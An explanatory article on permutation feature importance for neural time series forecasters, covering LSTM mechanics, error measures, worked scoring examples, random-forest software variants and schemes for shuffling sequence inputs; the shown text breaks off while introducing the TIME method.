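# Permutation feature importance in neural time series forecasting

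## Recurrent forecasters and why they are hard to interpret

Permutation feature importance measures how much a trained model depends on one of its inputs. An analyst shuffles that input's values, runs the model again and records the rise in error, which is the input's permutation score. The method comes from work on random forests (collections of decision trees), where it is called mean decrease in accuracy. It uses only a model's inputs and outputs, so it applies to any predictive model.

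Permutation feature importance can be applied to neural networks that forecast time series. A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as hourly electricity demand or monthly inflation. A forecaster is a trained model that predicts future values of a series from its past values and other inputs. In *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, Petneházi (2019) computed permutation scores for two kinds of network that forecast hourly bicycle rentals. He found the scores useful but did not think they explained much about the networks. How much they could explain depends on how the network uses its inputs.

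### Lags, windows and horizons

A lag is a past value of the series used as an input. In hourly data, lag 1 is the value one hour earlier, lag 24 is the value at the same hour the day before, and lag 168 is the value at the same hour the week before. Petneházi's networks took 23 inputs: six lags (1, 2, 3, 24, 48 and 168), calendar variables and a trend variable.

A recurrent network takes these inputs as a window of consecutive rows, one per time step. Petneházi's windows were 16 hours long. Since each row has its own lags, the same measurement can appear in a window several times. The count for 5 p.m., for example, is lag 1 in the 6 p.m. row, lag 2 in the 7 p.m. row and lag 3 in the 8 p.m. row. The lag 168 column adds values from a week earlier, which a 16-hour window would not otherwise contain.

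The horizon is the number of steps ahead being forecast. A network with a single output forecasts one step ahead. To forecast further, its own predictions must be fed back in as lags for the next step, so errors accumulate. In Petneházi's test, the typical error of the LSTM, one of his two kinds of network, rose from 46 rentals at one step to 91 over several. A network can instead output the whole horizon at once. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, describe a version in which each step of the horizon has its own output weights.

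### Properties of a series and measures of error

Lags are useful because most series resemble their own recent past. Autocorrelation, the correlation of a series with its own past values, measures the resemblance. For a series $y_1, \dots, y_T$ with mean $\bar y$, the autocorrelation at lag $k$ is

$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{t=k+1}^{T}(y_t-\bar y)(y_{t-k}-\bar y)}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_t-\bar y)^2}.$$

A value near 1 means high values tend to follow high values $k$ steps later, and a value near 0 means there is no linear relation at that distance.

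A series is stationary if its statistical properties do not depend on when one observes it. Trends and seasons both break this condition, but irregular cycles do not. The OTexts textbook chapter *ARIMA models* gives the example of the yearly count of Canadian lynx furs. The lynx population rises and crashes with its food supply, but nobody can predict the timing of the crashes far in advance, so the series is stationary. Google's share price over 2015 was not stationary, although its daily changes were. Autocorrelations typically drop quickly towards zero in a stationary series and decline slowly in a non-stationary one.

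Both properties affect how one should test a forecaster. If the test hours were a random sample of all hours, most would have near neighbours in the training data, and autocorrelation would make the test too easy. The usual remedy is a chronological split, in which the model is trained on the earlier part of the series and tested on the later part. Petneházi trained on the first 70% and tested on the last 30%, so that "we always test the future". He concedes that a single test period may not be enough to judge a model.

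Three measures of error recur in this literature. Write $\hat y_t$ for the forecast of $y_t$, and let $n$ be the number of forecasts in the test period. The mean squared error is

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(y_t-\hat y_t)^2,$$

and its square root is in the units of the series. R-squared compares the squared errors with those of a constant forecast at the mean:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n}(y_t-\hat y_t)^2}{\sum_{t=1}^{n}(y_t-\bar y)^2}.$$

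It equals 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts as good as predicting the mean, and less than 0 for worse ones. Mean directional accuracy is the share of steps at which the forecast is on the correct side of the previous value, meaning that $\hat y_t - y_{t-1}$ and $y_t - y_{t-1}$ have the same sign.

These measures can give conflicting results. For example, on a stationary series with lag 1 autocorrelation $r_1$, a forecaster that copies the previous value has a mean squared error of $2(1-r_1)$ times the variance, so its R-squared is about $2r_1-1$. If $r_1$ is 0.95, R-squared is about 0.90, even though the model has learned nothing. The model never predicts a rise, so its directional accuracy is only the share of steps without one. R-squared can also stay the same while the error grows. Petneházi's LSTM forecasts had an R-squared of 0.96 both on data held out from within the training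 period and on the later test period, but the root mean squared error rose from 31 to 46. R-squared did not fall because rentals varied more in the later period.

### How an LSTM processes a window

A plain recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, and updates it at every time step using the current inputs and its previous values. Such networks are hard to train, and the influence of early steps tends to fade. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in 1997 to deal with this. It adds a longer-lasting memory, a second list called the cell state, and gates that control what enters and leaves it.

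Let $x_t$ be the inputs at step $t$, $h_{t-1}$ the previous hidden state and $c_{t-1}$ the previous cell state. The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vectors $b$ hold the weights that training sets. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, $\tanh$ squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The three gates have the same form, each with its own weights:

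$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$

is the input gate, the fraction of new content to write into each entry of the cell state;

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$

is the forget gate, the fraction of each old entry to keep (so a value of 1 means that nothing is lost);

$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$

is the output gate, the fraction of each entry to expose at this step. The new content comes from the same ingredients, with $\tanh$ in place of $\sigma$:

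$$g_t = \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c).$$

The cell state then becomes

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t,$$

which is the retained part of the old memory plus the admitted part of the new content. The hidden state is the exposed part of the result:

$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t).$$

Suppose one entry of the cell state is 2.0, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.5 and the new content is 0.4. The entry becomes 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 2.0. If the output gate is 0.5, the hidden state receives 0.5 × tanh(2.0), or about 0.48. The network repeats this calculation with the same weights for every row of the window, and the forecast is a weighted sum of the entries of the last hidden state, plus a constant. In a 16-row window, content from the first row passes through 15 further forget gates. About a fifth of it remains at the end if each gate is 0.9, and 86% if each is 0.99. Because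 the gates depend on the inputs, how long content stays in memory differs from one window to the next.

The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is simpler than the LSTM. It has two gates, an update gate $z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z)$ and a reset gate $r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r)$, and no separate cell state. Its hidden state $h_t = (1-z_t)\odot \tilde h_t + z_t \odot h_{t-1}$ blends the previous state with new content $\tilde h_t = \tanh(W_h x_t + U_h(h_{t-1} \odot r_t) + b_h)$. In Petneházi's comparison, the GRU forecast about as well as the LSTM.

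### Recurrent networks in 2026

Pretrained forecasters now compete strongly with the LSTM. They learn from very large collections of series and then forecast a new series without further training. Most are transformers, networks that relate the positions in a window directly to one another instead of passing a state from step to step. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) presented a Google transformer with 330 million parameters, trained on more than a trillion time points. The model ranked first among pretrained models on three public benchmarks when it came out in August.

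Recurrent models remain competitive, though. *TiRex-2* (Podest, Pichler and colleagues, 2026) presents a pretrained forecaster built on xLSTM, a successor to the LSTM. With matched training data, the model beats the transformer Chronos-2 on one benchmark, and it trails a larger Chronos-2 on another. The computation it needs for each new observation stays constant however long the history, which suits data that arrive continuously. *Time Flies When You Parallelise* (2026) reports that in November a recurrent model took the lead on fev-bench, a set of 100 forecasting tasks. That model's recurrence over time differs from the LSTM's. In an LSTM, the old hidden state goes through $\sigma$ and $\tanh$ at each step, so the steps must be computed in order. If the update is linear in the old state, say $s_t = a_t s_{t-1} + b_t$, two steps combine into one formula, $s_2 = a_2 a_1 s_0 + a_2 b_1 + b_2$,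 and a computer can work on many steps in parallel.

Such rankings need some caution because, according to a 2025 count cited in *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), only about 6% of the 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 pretrained forecasters had never appeared in any model's training data. A test on one's own data is more informative. For example, Za'ter and Hodge (2026) forecast electricity demand in Texas a day ahead in *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications*. A classic LSTM trained from scratch had a normalised mean absolute error of 3.76%, which was better than the 7.77% of an earlier TimesFM without further training, but worse than the 2.82% of the same TimesFM after further training on the data used to train the LSTM.

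### Coefficients and weights

The older way to forecast from lags is a linear autoregression, a weighted sum of past values. One of the examples in the OTexts chapter is

$$y_t = 8 + 1.3\,y_{t-1} - 0.7\,y_{t-2} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise. Anyone can read this model. If the last value had been one unit higher, and the value before it the same, the next forecast would be 1.3 units higher. The forecast after that would be 1.3 × 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.99 units higher. These answers hold at every level of the series and at every date, and no part of the model is left over to explain.

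An LSTM weight permits no such reading. Take the weight $w$ that connects one input to the forget gate of one entry of the cell state. Through that gate, a small increase in the input changes the entry at the rate

$$f_t\,(1-f_t)\,w\,c_{t-1}.$$

The last factor is the value already stored in the memory. With $w = 0.5$ and a forget gate of 0.9, the rate is +0.09 when that value is 2, −0.09 when it is −2, and zero when it is 0. So even though the weight is fixed, increasing the input raises the memory in some windows and lowers it in others. This is only the effect through the forget gate at one step. The input also acts through the other two gates and the new content, and each of these effects feeds into the gates of every later step.

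The number of weights makes interpretation harder. Petneházi's LSTM was tiny by present standards, with 32 entries in its hidden state, but it had 4 × 32 × (23 + 32 + 1) = 7,168 weights before the output layer. Individual weights also have no stable identity, because renumbering the 32 entries in any order, and moving their weights with them, gives a network that makes exactly the same forecasts. Petneházi calls interpreting such weights "pretty hard", which seems to understate the difficulty.

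Transformers are also hard to interpret, although their attention weights look like coefficients. These weights determine how strongly each position in the window counts in an average. Chen and Wang point out that the network recomputes them for every window. The weights alone are not evidence that one series helps to predict another.

### Three questions

Petneházi writes that analysts study time series either to forecast them or to understand the processes that drive them, and that neural networks are particularly bad at helping with the understanding. He says importance measures "solve this problem partly", referring to understanding what drives bicycle rentals. Later, discussing the network itself, he calls them "only a tiny step towards understanding recurrent neural networks". A permutation score directly measures how one trained model's error responds when its inputs change, not what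 drives rentals or how the network works.

There are three separate questions: which inputs this forecaster relies on, which inputs carry information about the future of the series (whether or not this forecaster uses it), and how the network turns its inputs into a forecast.

In the Texas study, Za'ter and Hodge trained several models to forecast solar power a day ahead, once from past output alone and once with weather data added. The weather data cut the error of PatchTST, a transformer, from 4.18% to 3.74%, but the LSTM's error fell only from 6.71% to 6.70%. Weather therefore carries information about solar output beyond what past output provides, and an analyst who had only the LSTM would have missed it.

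It is still unclear whether the LSTM relied on the weather. It may have ignored the new inputs, or it may equally have used them in place of some of the past values and ended up with the same error. In the second case, shuffling the weather would make its forecasts much worse. Chen and Wang similarly warn that when a network trained with penalties that switch off unhelpful inputs excludes an input, that alone does not establish anything about the population the data came from.

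Za'ter and Hodge also argue that the LSTM fails to benefit because it has to compress everything into a single hidden state that it updates step by step, which dilutes the effect of particular weather events. This account of how the network works is plausible, but error figures cannot confirm it, since a network that had simply trained badly could produce the same ones. Testing it would require examining what the hidden state holds when the weather changes.

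## Computing a permutation score

A permutation score could have shown whether the LSTM in the Texas solar forecasts relied on the weather data. An analyst needs only the trained network and a test period to compute one.

### The procedure

For a single input, the steps are as follows.

1. Train the forecaster once and leave its weights alone from then on.
2. Run it on the test period and record the error.
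3. Shuffle the values of one input across the rows of the test period. Keep the other inputs and the outcomes in their places.
4. Run the same forecaster on the altered data, without retraining, and record the new error.
5. Subtract the error of step 2 from the new error.
6. Put the original values back, draw a new random order and repeat steps 3 to 5.
7. Average the differences.

The analyst then does the same for each of the other inputs. Let $E_0$ be the error in step 2, $E_{j,k}$ the error after the $k$-th shuffle of input $j$, and $K$ the number of shuffles. The permutation score of input $j$ is

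$$S_j = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}E_{j,k} - E_0.$$

Some authors divide instead of subtracting:

$$R_j = \frac{1}{E_0}\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}E_{j,k}.$$

If a model makes no use of an input, the difference is exactly 0 and the ratio exactly 1. Both can also be lower. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018), which uses the ratio, describes a model that treats an input and the outcome as positively correlated when the correlation is negative. Shuffling that input removes a misleading signal, so the error falls. In a short test period, a slightly negative difference may also be due to chance.

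Shuffling an input across rows keeps the same values, so its mean and spread do not change, but it separates each value from its original outcome. It also separates each value from the original values of the other inputs, which distorts the scores of correlated inputs.

With $n$ forecasts in the test period, $p$ inputs and $K$ shuffles of each input, the procedure takes $n(1+pK)$ forward passes. A forward pass is one run of the network from inputs to forecast. Petneházi's networks had 23 inputs, so shuffling each one 30 times would mean 691 runs through the test period. That usually takes little computation compared with training. A refit comparison, which retrains the model without an input and measures how much the error rises, would require training the same network 23 more times.

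### A worked example

An example forecaster has a single input, lag 1, and predicts 5 plus 0.8 times lag 1. The table shows four separate rows from a test period, first with the lag values in their original order and then with them reordered to 30, 10, 40, 20.

| Lag 1 | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error | Shuffled lag 1 | New forecast | New squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 14 | 1 | 30 | 29 | 225 |
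| 20 | 21 | 20 | 1 | 10 | 13 | 49 |
| 30 | 29 | 29 | 0 | 40 | 37 | 64 |
| 40 | 37 | 38 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 289 |

The mean squared error is 0.75 before the shuffle and 156.75 after it, a difference of 156. Reversing the column instead raises the error to 324.75, and a shuffle that happens to return the original order leaves it at 0.75. Because the result depends so much on the ordering, the procedure repeats the shuffle and averages the results.

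Four rows have only 24 orderings, so the error can be averaged over all of them. Across these orderings, each outcome is paired with each of the four forecasts equally often, so the average equals the mean error over the 16 possible pairs, which is 162.75. Subtracting the unpermuted error of 0.75 gives a permutation score of 162. As a ratio, the score is 162.75 / 0.75 = 217.

Fisher and colleagues prefer to leave out the pairs that really occurred, since in those pairs the input has not been separated from its outcome. The mean over the remaining 12 pairs is 216.75, and the score becomes 216. The gap between 162 and 216 is large because the sample is tiny. The two scores always differ by a factor of $n/(n-1)$, which is 4/3 here and 1.0002 with 5,000 rows. Going through every pair of 5,000 rows would take nearly 25 million predictions per input, so Fisher and colleagues also offer a shortcut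 that cuts the sample in half and swaps the input's values between the halves, which needs only a single run through the data.

### Breiman's random forests

Breiman introduced the score in *Random Forests* (2001) because he found a forest "impenetrable as far as simple interpretations of its mechanism go". The algorithm grows each tree on a random sample of the rows, drawn with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of them. The score uses these out-of-bag rows as test data for that tree, so no data has to be set aside.

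After growing each tree, Breiman shuffled one input's values across the tree's out-of-bag rows, ran those rows down the tree and saved the predicted classes. Once all the trees were grown, he classified each row by a vote of its saved predictions and calculated the error rate. He reported the percentage increase over the error rate with all inputs intact, which is the ratio form minus 1.

One of Breiman's random forest examples used the votes of 435 members of the US Congress on 16 issues to predict their party. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error. A forest trained on that vote alone was wrong 4.3% of the time, about as often as a forest trained on all 16, so the input with the high score was sufficient by itself.

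In Breiman's diabetes example, variable 2 had by far the highest score, followed by variables 8 and 6. A forest with variable 2 alone had an error of 29.7%, compared with 23.1% for all the variables. Adding variable 8 to variable 2 reduced the error only to 29.4%, while adding variable 6 instead reduced it to 26.4%. Breiman attributed this to variable 8 carrying some of the same information as variable 2. A high score therefore does not mean that an input would add much to a model that already has the others, and Breiman called the approach "only a beginning".

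The method depends little on decision trees. A neural forecaster is normally a single network trained on the whole training period, so it has no out-of-bag rows, but a later test period can replace them.

### The score of a linear model

For a linear model one can work the score out with algebra, which helps in judging what its size means. Let the forecast be $\hat y_t = b_0 + \sum_k b_k x_{tk}$, with error $e_t = y_t - \hat y_t$. Suppose a shuffle puts the value $x'_{tj}$ where $x_{tj}$ used to be. The forecast moves by $b_j(x'_{tj}-x_{tj})$, and the new squared error is

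$$\bigl(e_t - b_j(x'_{tj}-x_{tj})\bigr)^2 = e_t^2 - 2b_j e_t(x'_{tj}-x_{tj}) + b_j^2(x'_{tj}-x_{tj})^2.$$

Now average over all rows and all orderings. The first term gives back the original error $E_0$. In the middle term $x'_{tj}$ averages out to the mean of the input, which leaves $2b_j\,\text{Cov}(e,x_j)$. The last term becomes $2b_j^2\,\text{Var}(x_j)$, because the mean squared difference between two independent draws from the same values is twice their variance. Subtracting $E_0$ leaves

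$$S_j = 2b_j^2\,\text{Var}(x_j) + 2b_j\,\text{Cov}(e,x_j).$$

Least squares makes the errors uncorrelated with every input in the training data. The covariance is then zero, so the score is twice the squared coefficient times the variance of the input. Hooker and Mentch (2019) state this as a theorem in *Please Stop Permuting Features*.

In the four-row example, the variance of lag 1 is 125, so the first part of the formula gives 2 × 0.64 × 125 = 160. The other 2 comes from the covariance, because "5 plus 0.8 times lag 1" is not quite the least-squares line for these rows. The least-squares line has a slope of 0.81 and a score of 164.03, all of it from the first part of the formula. On a real test period, the covariance will rarely be exactly zero, and it grows if the relation between input and outcome has changed since training.

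Changing the units of an input does not affect its score. Converting temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, multiplies the variance by 3.24 and divides the squared coefficient by the same number. But scores do depend on the units of the outcome, so raw scores from different series are not comparable. Expressing demand in megawatts instead of kilowatts divides every score by a million.

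The score also depends on how much the input varies during the test period. A temperature coefficient fitted on whole years produces a smaller score when the test period is a single mild month than when it is a full year.

Squaring also exaggerates the differences between coefficients and removes their signs. The OTexts autoregression, with coefficients of 1.3 and −0.7 on its two lags, would give lag 1 a score about 3.4 times that of lag 2, since both lags have the same variance. A reader could not tell from the scores that the forecast rises with lag 1 and falls with lag 2.

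The factor of 2 reflects the difference between shuffling an input and removing it. If the four-row forecaster lost lag 1 and predicted the mean outcome every time, its mean squared error would be about 83. With lag 1 shuffled, the error is 162.75. The forecaster still uses the shuffled values as if they were correct, so its forecasts vary as much as before, and the error from using false values adds to the error from the missing information. A permutation score therefore measures the damage from corrupting an input, which in a simple case like this is about double the damage from losing it.

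The result extends to some nonlinear models. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre, 2013) considers models that add up a separate curve for each input. If the model is the true one, each score is twice the variance of that input's curve. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) shows that for any model that predicts perfectly, additive or not, the squared-error score equals the mean squared change in the forecast when the input is shuffled. Neither result applies directly to an LSTM, which is not additive and does not predict perfectly. The linear formula can still be used to test the code that scores an LSTM, because the same code should reproduce the formula when run on a least-squares regression and its training data.

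### Training data or held-out data

Hooker and Mentch note that one can compute the score on training or test data. The two results may differ a great deal. *Feature Importance*, a book chapter on the method, describes a model trained on 200 rows with 50 inputs of pure noise. The model overfitted to chance patterns in the training rows, so many inputs looked important on those rows. On new data, nearly all the ratios were close to 1.

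Both results are correct. The model did depend on the noise, as the training data show, but this dependence was of no use on the test data. *Permutation feature importance*, a page in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, suggests comparing the two results, because an input that matters on the training data but not on held-out data may cause overfitting.

Fisher and colleagues prove that one can train and score a model on the same data if there are enough rows and the class of models is restricted enough. Their proof assumes independent observations, but autocorrelated rows are not independent, and the class of LSTMs with thousands of weights is not very restricted. Scoring a forecaster on the later test period is safer, and it also matches how people will use the model.

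### Choosing the error measure

The procedure works with any measure of error or skill. If higher values are better, as with R-squared, the order of subtraction is reversed so that a positive score still means shuffling made the forecasts worse. The next table shows three measures applied to the four-row example.

| Measure | Original order | Average over 24 orderings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.75 | 162.75 | 162 |
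| R-squared | 0.99 | −0.97 | 1.96 |
| Mean directional accuracy | 75% | 68.75% | 6.25 points |

On a given test period, R-squared is one minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the outcomes, so permutation scores based on either measure rank the inputs in the same order. The R-squared version has the advantage of being free of units. It is not a share of anything, however, and can exceed 1. A score of 1.96 is possible because R-squared can fall far below zero when an input is shuffled.

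With directional accuracy, by contrast, the forecaster's only input hardly seems to matter. The shuffled forecasts still lie between 13 and 37, so in any order they are above a previous value of 10 and below a previous value of 40, which is often enough to get the direction right. Someone who trades on the direction of a price may want this measure, but a low permutation score based on it does not show that the forecaster ignores the input.

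Directional accuracy compares the forecast with the previous value, which is lag 1. When lag 1 is shuffled, the program has to read the previous values from an untouched copy of the data. If it reads them from the shuffled column, the comparison is wrong. In the ordering 30, 10, 40, 20, this mistake makes accuracy appear to rise from 75% to 100%, when it actually falls to 50%.

Measures often disagree less than this. In an example with medical data, the scikit-learn page scores one linear model by R-squared, squared error and percentage error. The ranking of the inputs hardly changes, but four inputs have importances clearly larger than the variation between shuffles under R-squared and squared error, and only three do under percentage error. The disagreement can be larger, according to the page. The forecasts from each shuffle can be reused, so calculating two or three measures takes almost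 no extra computation.

The choice between difference and ratio matters most for accurate models. Replacing the four-row forecaster with the least-squares line lowers the original error from 0.75 to 0.675. The difference rises only from 162 to 164, but the ratio rises from 217 to 244. A ratio this large mostly reflects the small original error.

In this literature, the abbreviation MDA can stand for mean decrease in accuracy or mean directional accuracy. Mean decrease in accuracy is a permutation score calculated for each input, while mean directional accuracy describes the forecasts of the whole model. An analysis can involve both if it scores each input by how much permuting it lowers directional accuracy, and the terms should then be written out in full.

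### Scores that add up to 1

Analysts often divide each score by the sum of all the scores, so that the results add up to 1 and can be charted as percentages. This discards the original size of the scores, which is the only evidence in them of whether the model has any skill.

Suppose a series has a variance of 100. One forecaster has a mean squared error of 20 and permutation scores of 96, 48 and 16 for its three inputs. Another has an error of 101, slightly worse than always predicting the mean, and scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After normalisation, both have importances of 60%, 30% and 10%. A forecaster with a single input always has an importance of 100% for that input if its score is positive.

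Negative scores can also push normalised values above 100% or below zero. For example, raw scores of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.5 become 150%, 75% and −125%. Taking absolute values avoids this but creates a worse problem, because an input whose shuffling improves the forecasts then ranks equal to one whose shuffling harms them by the same amount. *Permutation Variable Importance*, the documentation of the H2O package, defines the score this way, as the absolute change in the error measure.

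Percentages are also misleading because permutation scores are not shares of the model's accuracy. In scikit-learn's medical example, the model has an R-squared of 0.356 on held-out data, but the four largest scores add up to 0.524.

It is better to report the raw scores next to the model's error and the error of a simple benchmark, such as repeating the previous value. If the model cannot beat the benchmark, its scores are of little interest. The scikit-learn page warns that an input that matters little to a bad model may matter a great deal to a good one.

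### Three versions in random-forest software

Forecasting studies often compare a neural network's feature importances with those of a random forest. This is risky because software packages define mean decrease in accuracy (MDA) differently. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, read the code of four popular packages and found three definitions.

- **Train/test:** the error of the whole forest on separate test data. This is the version in scikit-learn, and the one that carries over to a neural forecaster.
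- **Breiman-Cutler:** the error of each single tree on its own out-of-bag rows, averaged over the trees. The R packages randomForest and ranger use it.
- **Ishwaran-Kogalur:** the error of the forest on out-of-bag rows, where each row's prediction comes only from trees that did not train on it. The R package randomForestSRC offers this version along with the other two.

Breiman's 2001 paper pools the trees' votes before counting errors, although Bénard and colleagues trace the tree-by-tree version to it. The tree-by-tree wording appears in the later software manual, which Ishwaran and Lu quote in *Standard errors and confidence intervals for variable importance in random forest regression*. The randomForest package also divides the result by its standard deviation. Bénard and colleagues consider this questionable because an input with no influence has a standard deviation near zero and could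 get a high score.

They then worked out what each version converges to as the data grow, using three quantities. $A$ is the variance that the best possible model can no longer explain once it loses the input. $B$ is the same quantity computed as if the input were independent of all the others. $C$ measures how far shuffling shifts the average prediction given the other inputs. It is zero when the inputs are independent and grows with the dependence between them. The train/test and Breiman-Cutler versions both converge to $A + B + C$, and the Ishwaran-Kogalur version converges to $A + C$.

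In the linear model, suppose two inputs have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, and the first has coefficient $b$. For that input, $A = b^2(1-\rho^2)$, $B = b^2$ and $C = b^2\rho^2$. These sum to $2b^2$ whatever the correlation, as in the formula above, because $C$ grows by as much as $A$ shrinks. At a correlation of 0.9, removing the input would increase the error by only $0.19b^2$, while $C$ accounts for $0.81b^2$ of the score. If the effect of one input depends on the value of another, $A$ and $C$ may not offset each other in this way, and the scores may then rank the inputs in the wrong order.

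The versions can also give different results on limited data. Bénard and colleagues simulated 1,000 rows with 200 inputs, in five groups of 40 strongly correlated ones. Only one input in each group affected the outcome. The Ishwaran-Kogalur version ranked these five inputs highest in 33% of cases, and the Breiman-Cutler version never did. A new measure by Bénard and colleagues did so in 90%, but it redraws the partitions inside the trees, so it cannot be used on a neural network.

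The proofs concern random forests and independent observations, so they are only a guide to what happens with an LSTM and a time series. They are still a reason to name the package and version when comparing a forest's scores with a network's. Even with independent inputs, the Ishwaran-Kogalur score converges to half the train/test score, and a reader could easily mistake that factor of 2 for a difference between the models.

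## Choosing how to shuffle a sequence

In a table, each row holds one value of an input, so shuffling the column has only one meaning. A recurrent forecaster uses a sequence of values of each input to make a single forecast. Petneházi's 16-hour windows, for example, contained 16 values of each of 23 inputs, or 368 numbers. Shuffling an input can therefore mean several operations, and the importance scores they produce for the same model and data can differ by a factor of ten.

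### The available schemes

The simplest scheme, which any code written for tables can carry out, is to shuffle the input's column before cutting the windows. As in a table, this breaks the values' link to the outcome and to the other inputs, but it also breaks their link to the values before and after them. A temperature that used to drift by a degree an hour now jumps from −5 to 20 to 8. The score measures how much worse the forecasts get, partly because information is lost and partly because the network is reacting to sequences unlike any in its training data. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) warns, about a related method, that ignoring dependencies between features creates unrealistic inputs, on which a model may behave arbitrarily.

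The problem is worse for finely sampled data. *Deep Learning Multi-Horizon Irradiance Nowcasting* (Eriksen, Nygård et al., 2026) scored an LSTM that forecasts sunlight up to 15 minutes ahead by shuffling each feature along the time axis ten times. The data had one reading every ten seconds. At that interval, consecutive readings of something like cloud cover are nearly always close in value, and shuffling them removes this smoothness.

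Alternatively, the analyst can cut the series into windows first, then give each window the complete run of one input from another window, chosen at random. This permutes all the positions in the run jointly. Each run keeps its real values and order but no longer matches the outcome or the other inputs in its window. Conditional permutation addresses the mismatch with the other inputs by picking replacements that fit them. The score measures how much the forecaster depends on having the right run. This method is the closest equivalent of shuffling a column in a table, because each window corresponds to a row. The runs should come from the whole test period, because two consecutive 16-hour windows share 15 hours, so swapping runs between them changes very little.

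A finer scheme replaces the value at one position, such as the last hour, and leaves the rest of the run unchanged. Captum, a library for explaining neural networks, shuffles each input value separately by default, which would give 368 scores for Petneházi's windows. The user can supply a mask that groups values to be shuffled together. A score for one position measures how much the forecast depends on that value when its neighbours are still correct, although the new value usually does not fit those neighbours.

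To test whether order matters, the analyst can shuffle the values within each window. This preserves their mean and maximum, so the error of a forecaster that uses only those does not change. A rise in error means that the forecaster uses when the values occurred, but not necessarily that it uses a trend. A forecaster that copies the last value also gets worse, because shuffling usually puts a different value last. *OrdShap* (2025) scores a feature's value and its position in the sequence separately.

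Finally, one can move contiguous blocks. Gohil, Cliff and colleagues (2025), in *Cross Mutual Information*, use this to test whether two series are related. They cut one series into blocks of equal length and shuffle the blocks, which breaks the link to the other series but keeps most of the autocorrelation. They advise making the blocks longer than the typical distance over which the series is autocorrelated. For a forecaster, the joins between blocks also matter. With 24-hour blocks, 15 out of every 24 windows of 16 hours contain a join, compared with 15 out of 168 if the blocks are a week long. Shifting the whole series in time, with the end wrapped round to the start, leaves only one join. There are fewer possible shifts than shuffles, though, and a shift of exactly 24 hours keeps the time of day aligned. Both variants answer roughly the same question as swapping runs, and they suit software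 that accepts only a complete series. (Blocks also have a separate use in estimating the uncertainty of a score.)

### A forecast from a difference

A small example shows how far the schemes can diverge. Suppose a forecaster predicts the last value of an input minus the one before it,

$$d = x_t - x_{t-1}.$$

The input has variance 1 and a lag 1 autocorrelation of 0.95, and the forecast errors are unrelated to the inputs. If a shuffle changes the forecast from $d$ to $d'$, the error changes from $e$ to $e-(d'-d)$. Squaring the new error gives a cross term that averages to zero because $e$ is unrelated to both forecasts. The permutation score is therefore the mean of $(d'-d)^2$.

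The true difference varies little, because neighbouring values are so alike:

$$\text{Var}(d) = 1 + 1 - 2\times 0.95 = 0.1.$$

When the analyst swaps whole runs, $d'$ is a real difference from an unrelated window. It has the same variance, and the score is

$$0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.$$

When the analyst shuffles the column before windowing, $d'$ is the difference between two unrelated values, which has a variance of 2. The score becomes

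$$2 + 0.1 = 2.1.$$

When the analyst replaces only the last value with an unrelated value $x'$, the value before it cancels out, since $d'-d = x'-x_t$. The score is

$$1 + 1 = 2.0.$$

All three numbers are correct, but they measure different things. A forecaster that lost the input and always predicted the mean would have a squared error 0.1 higher. The 0.2 from swapping runs is twice that increase, the same factor of 2 as for a single column in a linear model. The 2.1 is 21 times that increase, and nearly all of it comes from jumps that the real series never makes. The 2.0 is the increase in error if a faulty sensor reported an unrelated value in the last hour after correct earlier readings. It is useful for judging how fragile the forecast is, but it greatly overstates what the input contributes.

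Column shuffling does not always give the higher score. The next table adds a forecaster that predicts the average of the last two values instead of their difference, under the same assumptions.

| Change to the input | Score, difference | Score, average |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the column before windowing | 2.1 | 1.48 |
| Swap whole runs | 0.2 | 1.95 |
| Replace only the last value | 2.0 | 0.5 |
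| Reorder the last two values at random | 0.2 | 0 |
| Move blocks of 24 values | 0.28 | 1.93 |
| Set every value to the mean | 0.1 | 0.98 |

If a forecaster uses the average, swapping runs increases its error most, because a real run from another window can be consistently too high or too low. Column shuffling combines two unrelated values, whose errors partly cancel out in the average. Comparing the two schemes takes little computation and can help show what a forecaster relies on. If column shuffling gives a much higher score than run swapping, the forecaster probably relies on small changes from one step to the next.

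The score also depends on how much of the run the analyst reorders. If the autocorrelation is multiplied by 0.95 with each step, reordering a full 16-value run raises the difference forecaster's error by about 0.58 instead of 0.2, because values from further apart end up next to each other.

Swapping runs is the best default for measuring the importance of an input as a whole. Shuffling single positions and reordering are better as follow-up tests on an input already found to matter.

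### Finding the window that matters

*Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models* (Sood and Craven, 2022) combines these steps in a method called TIME. For each input, TIME first swaps whole runs between instances (windows with their outcomes) and averages the rise in error. If the input matters, TIME then looks for the part of the run responsible.

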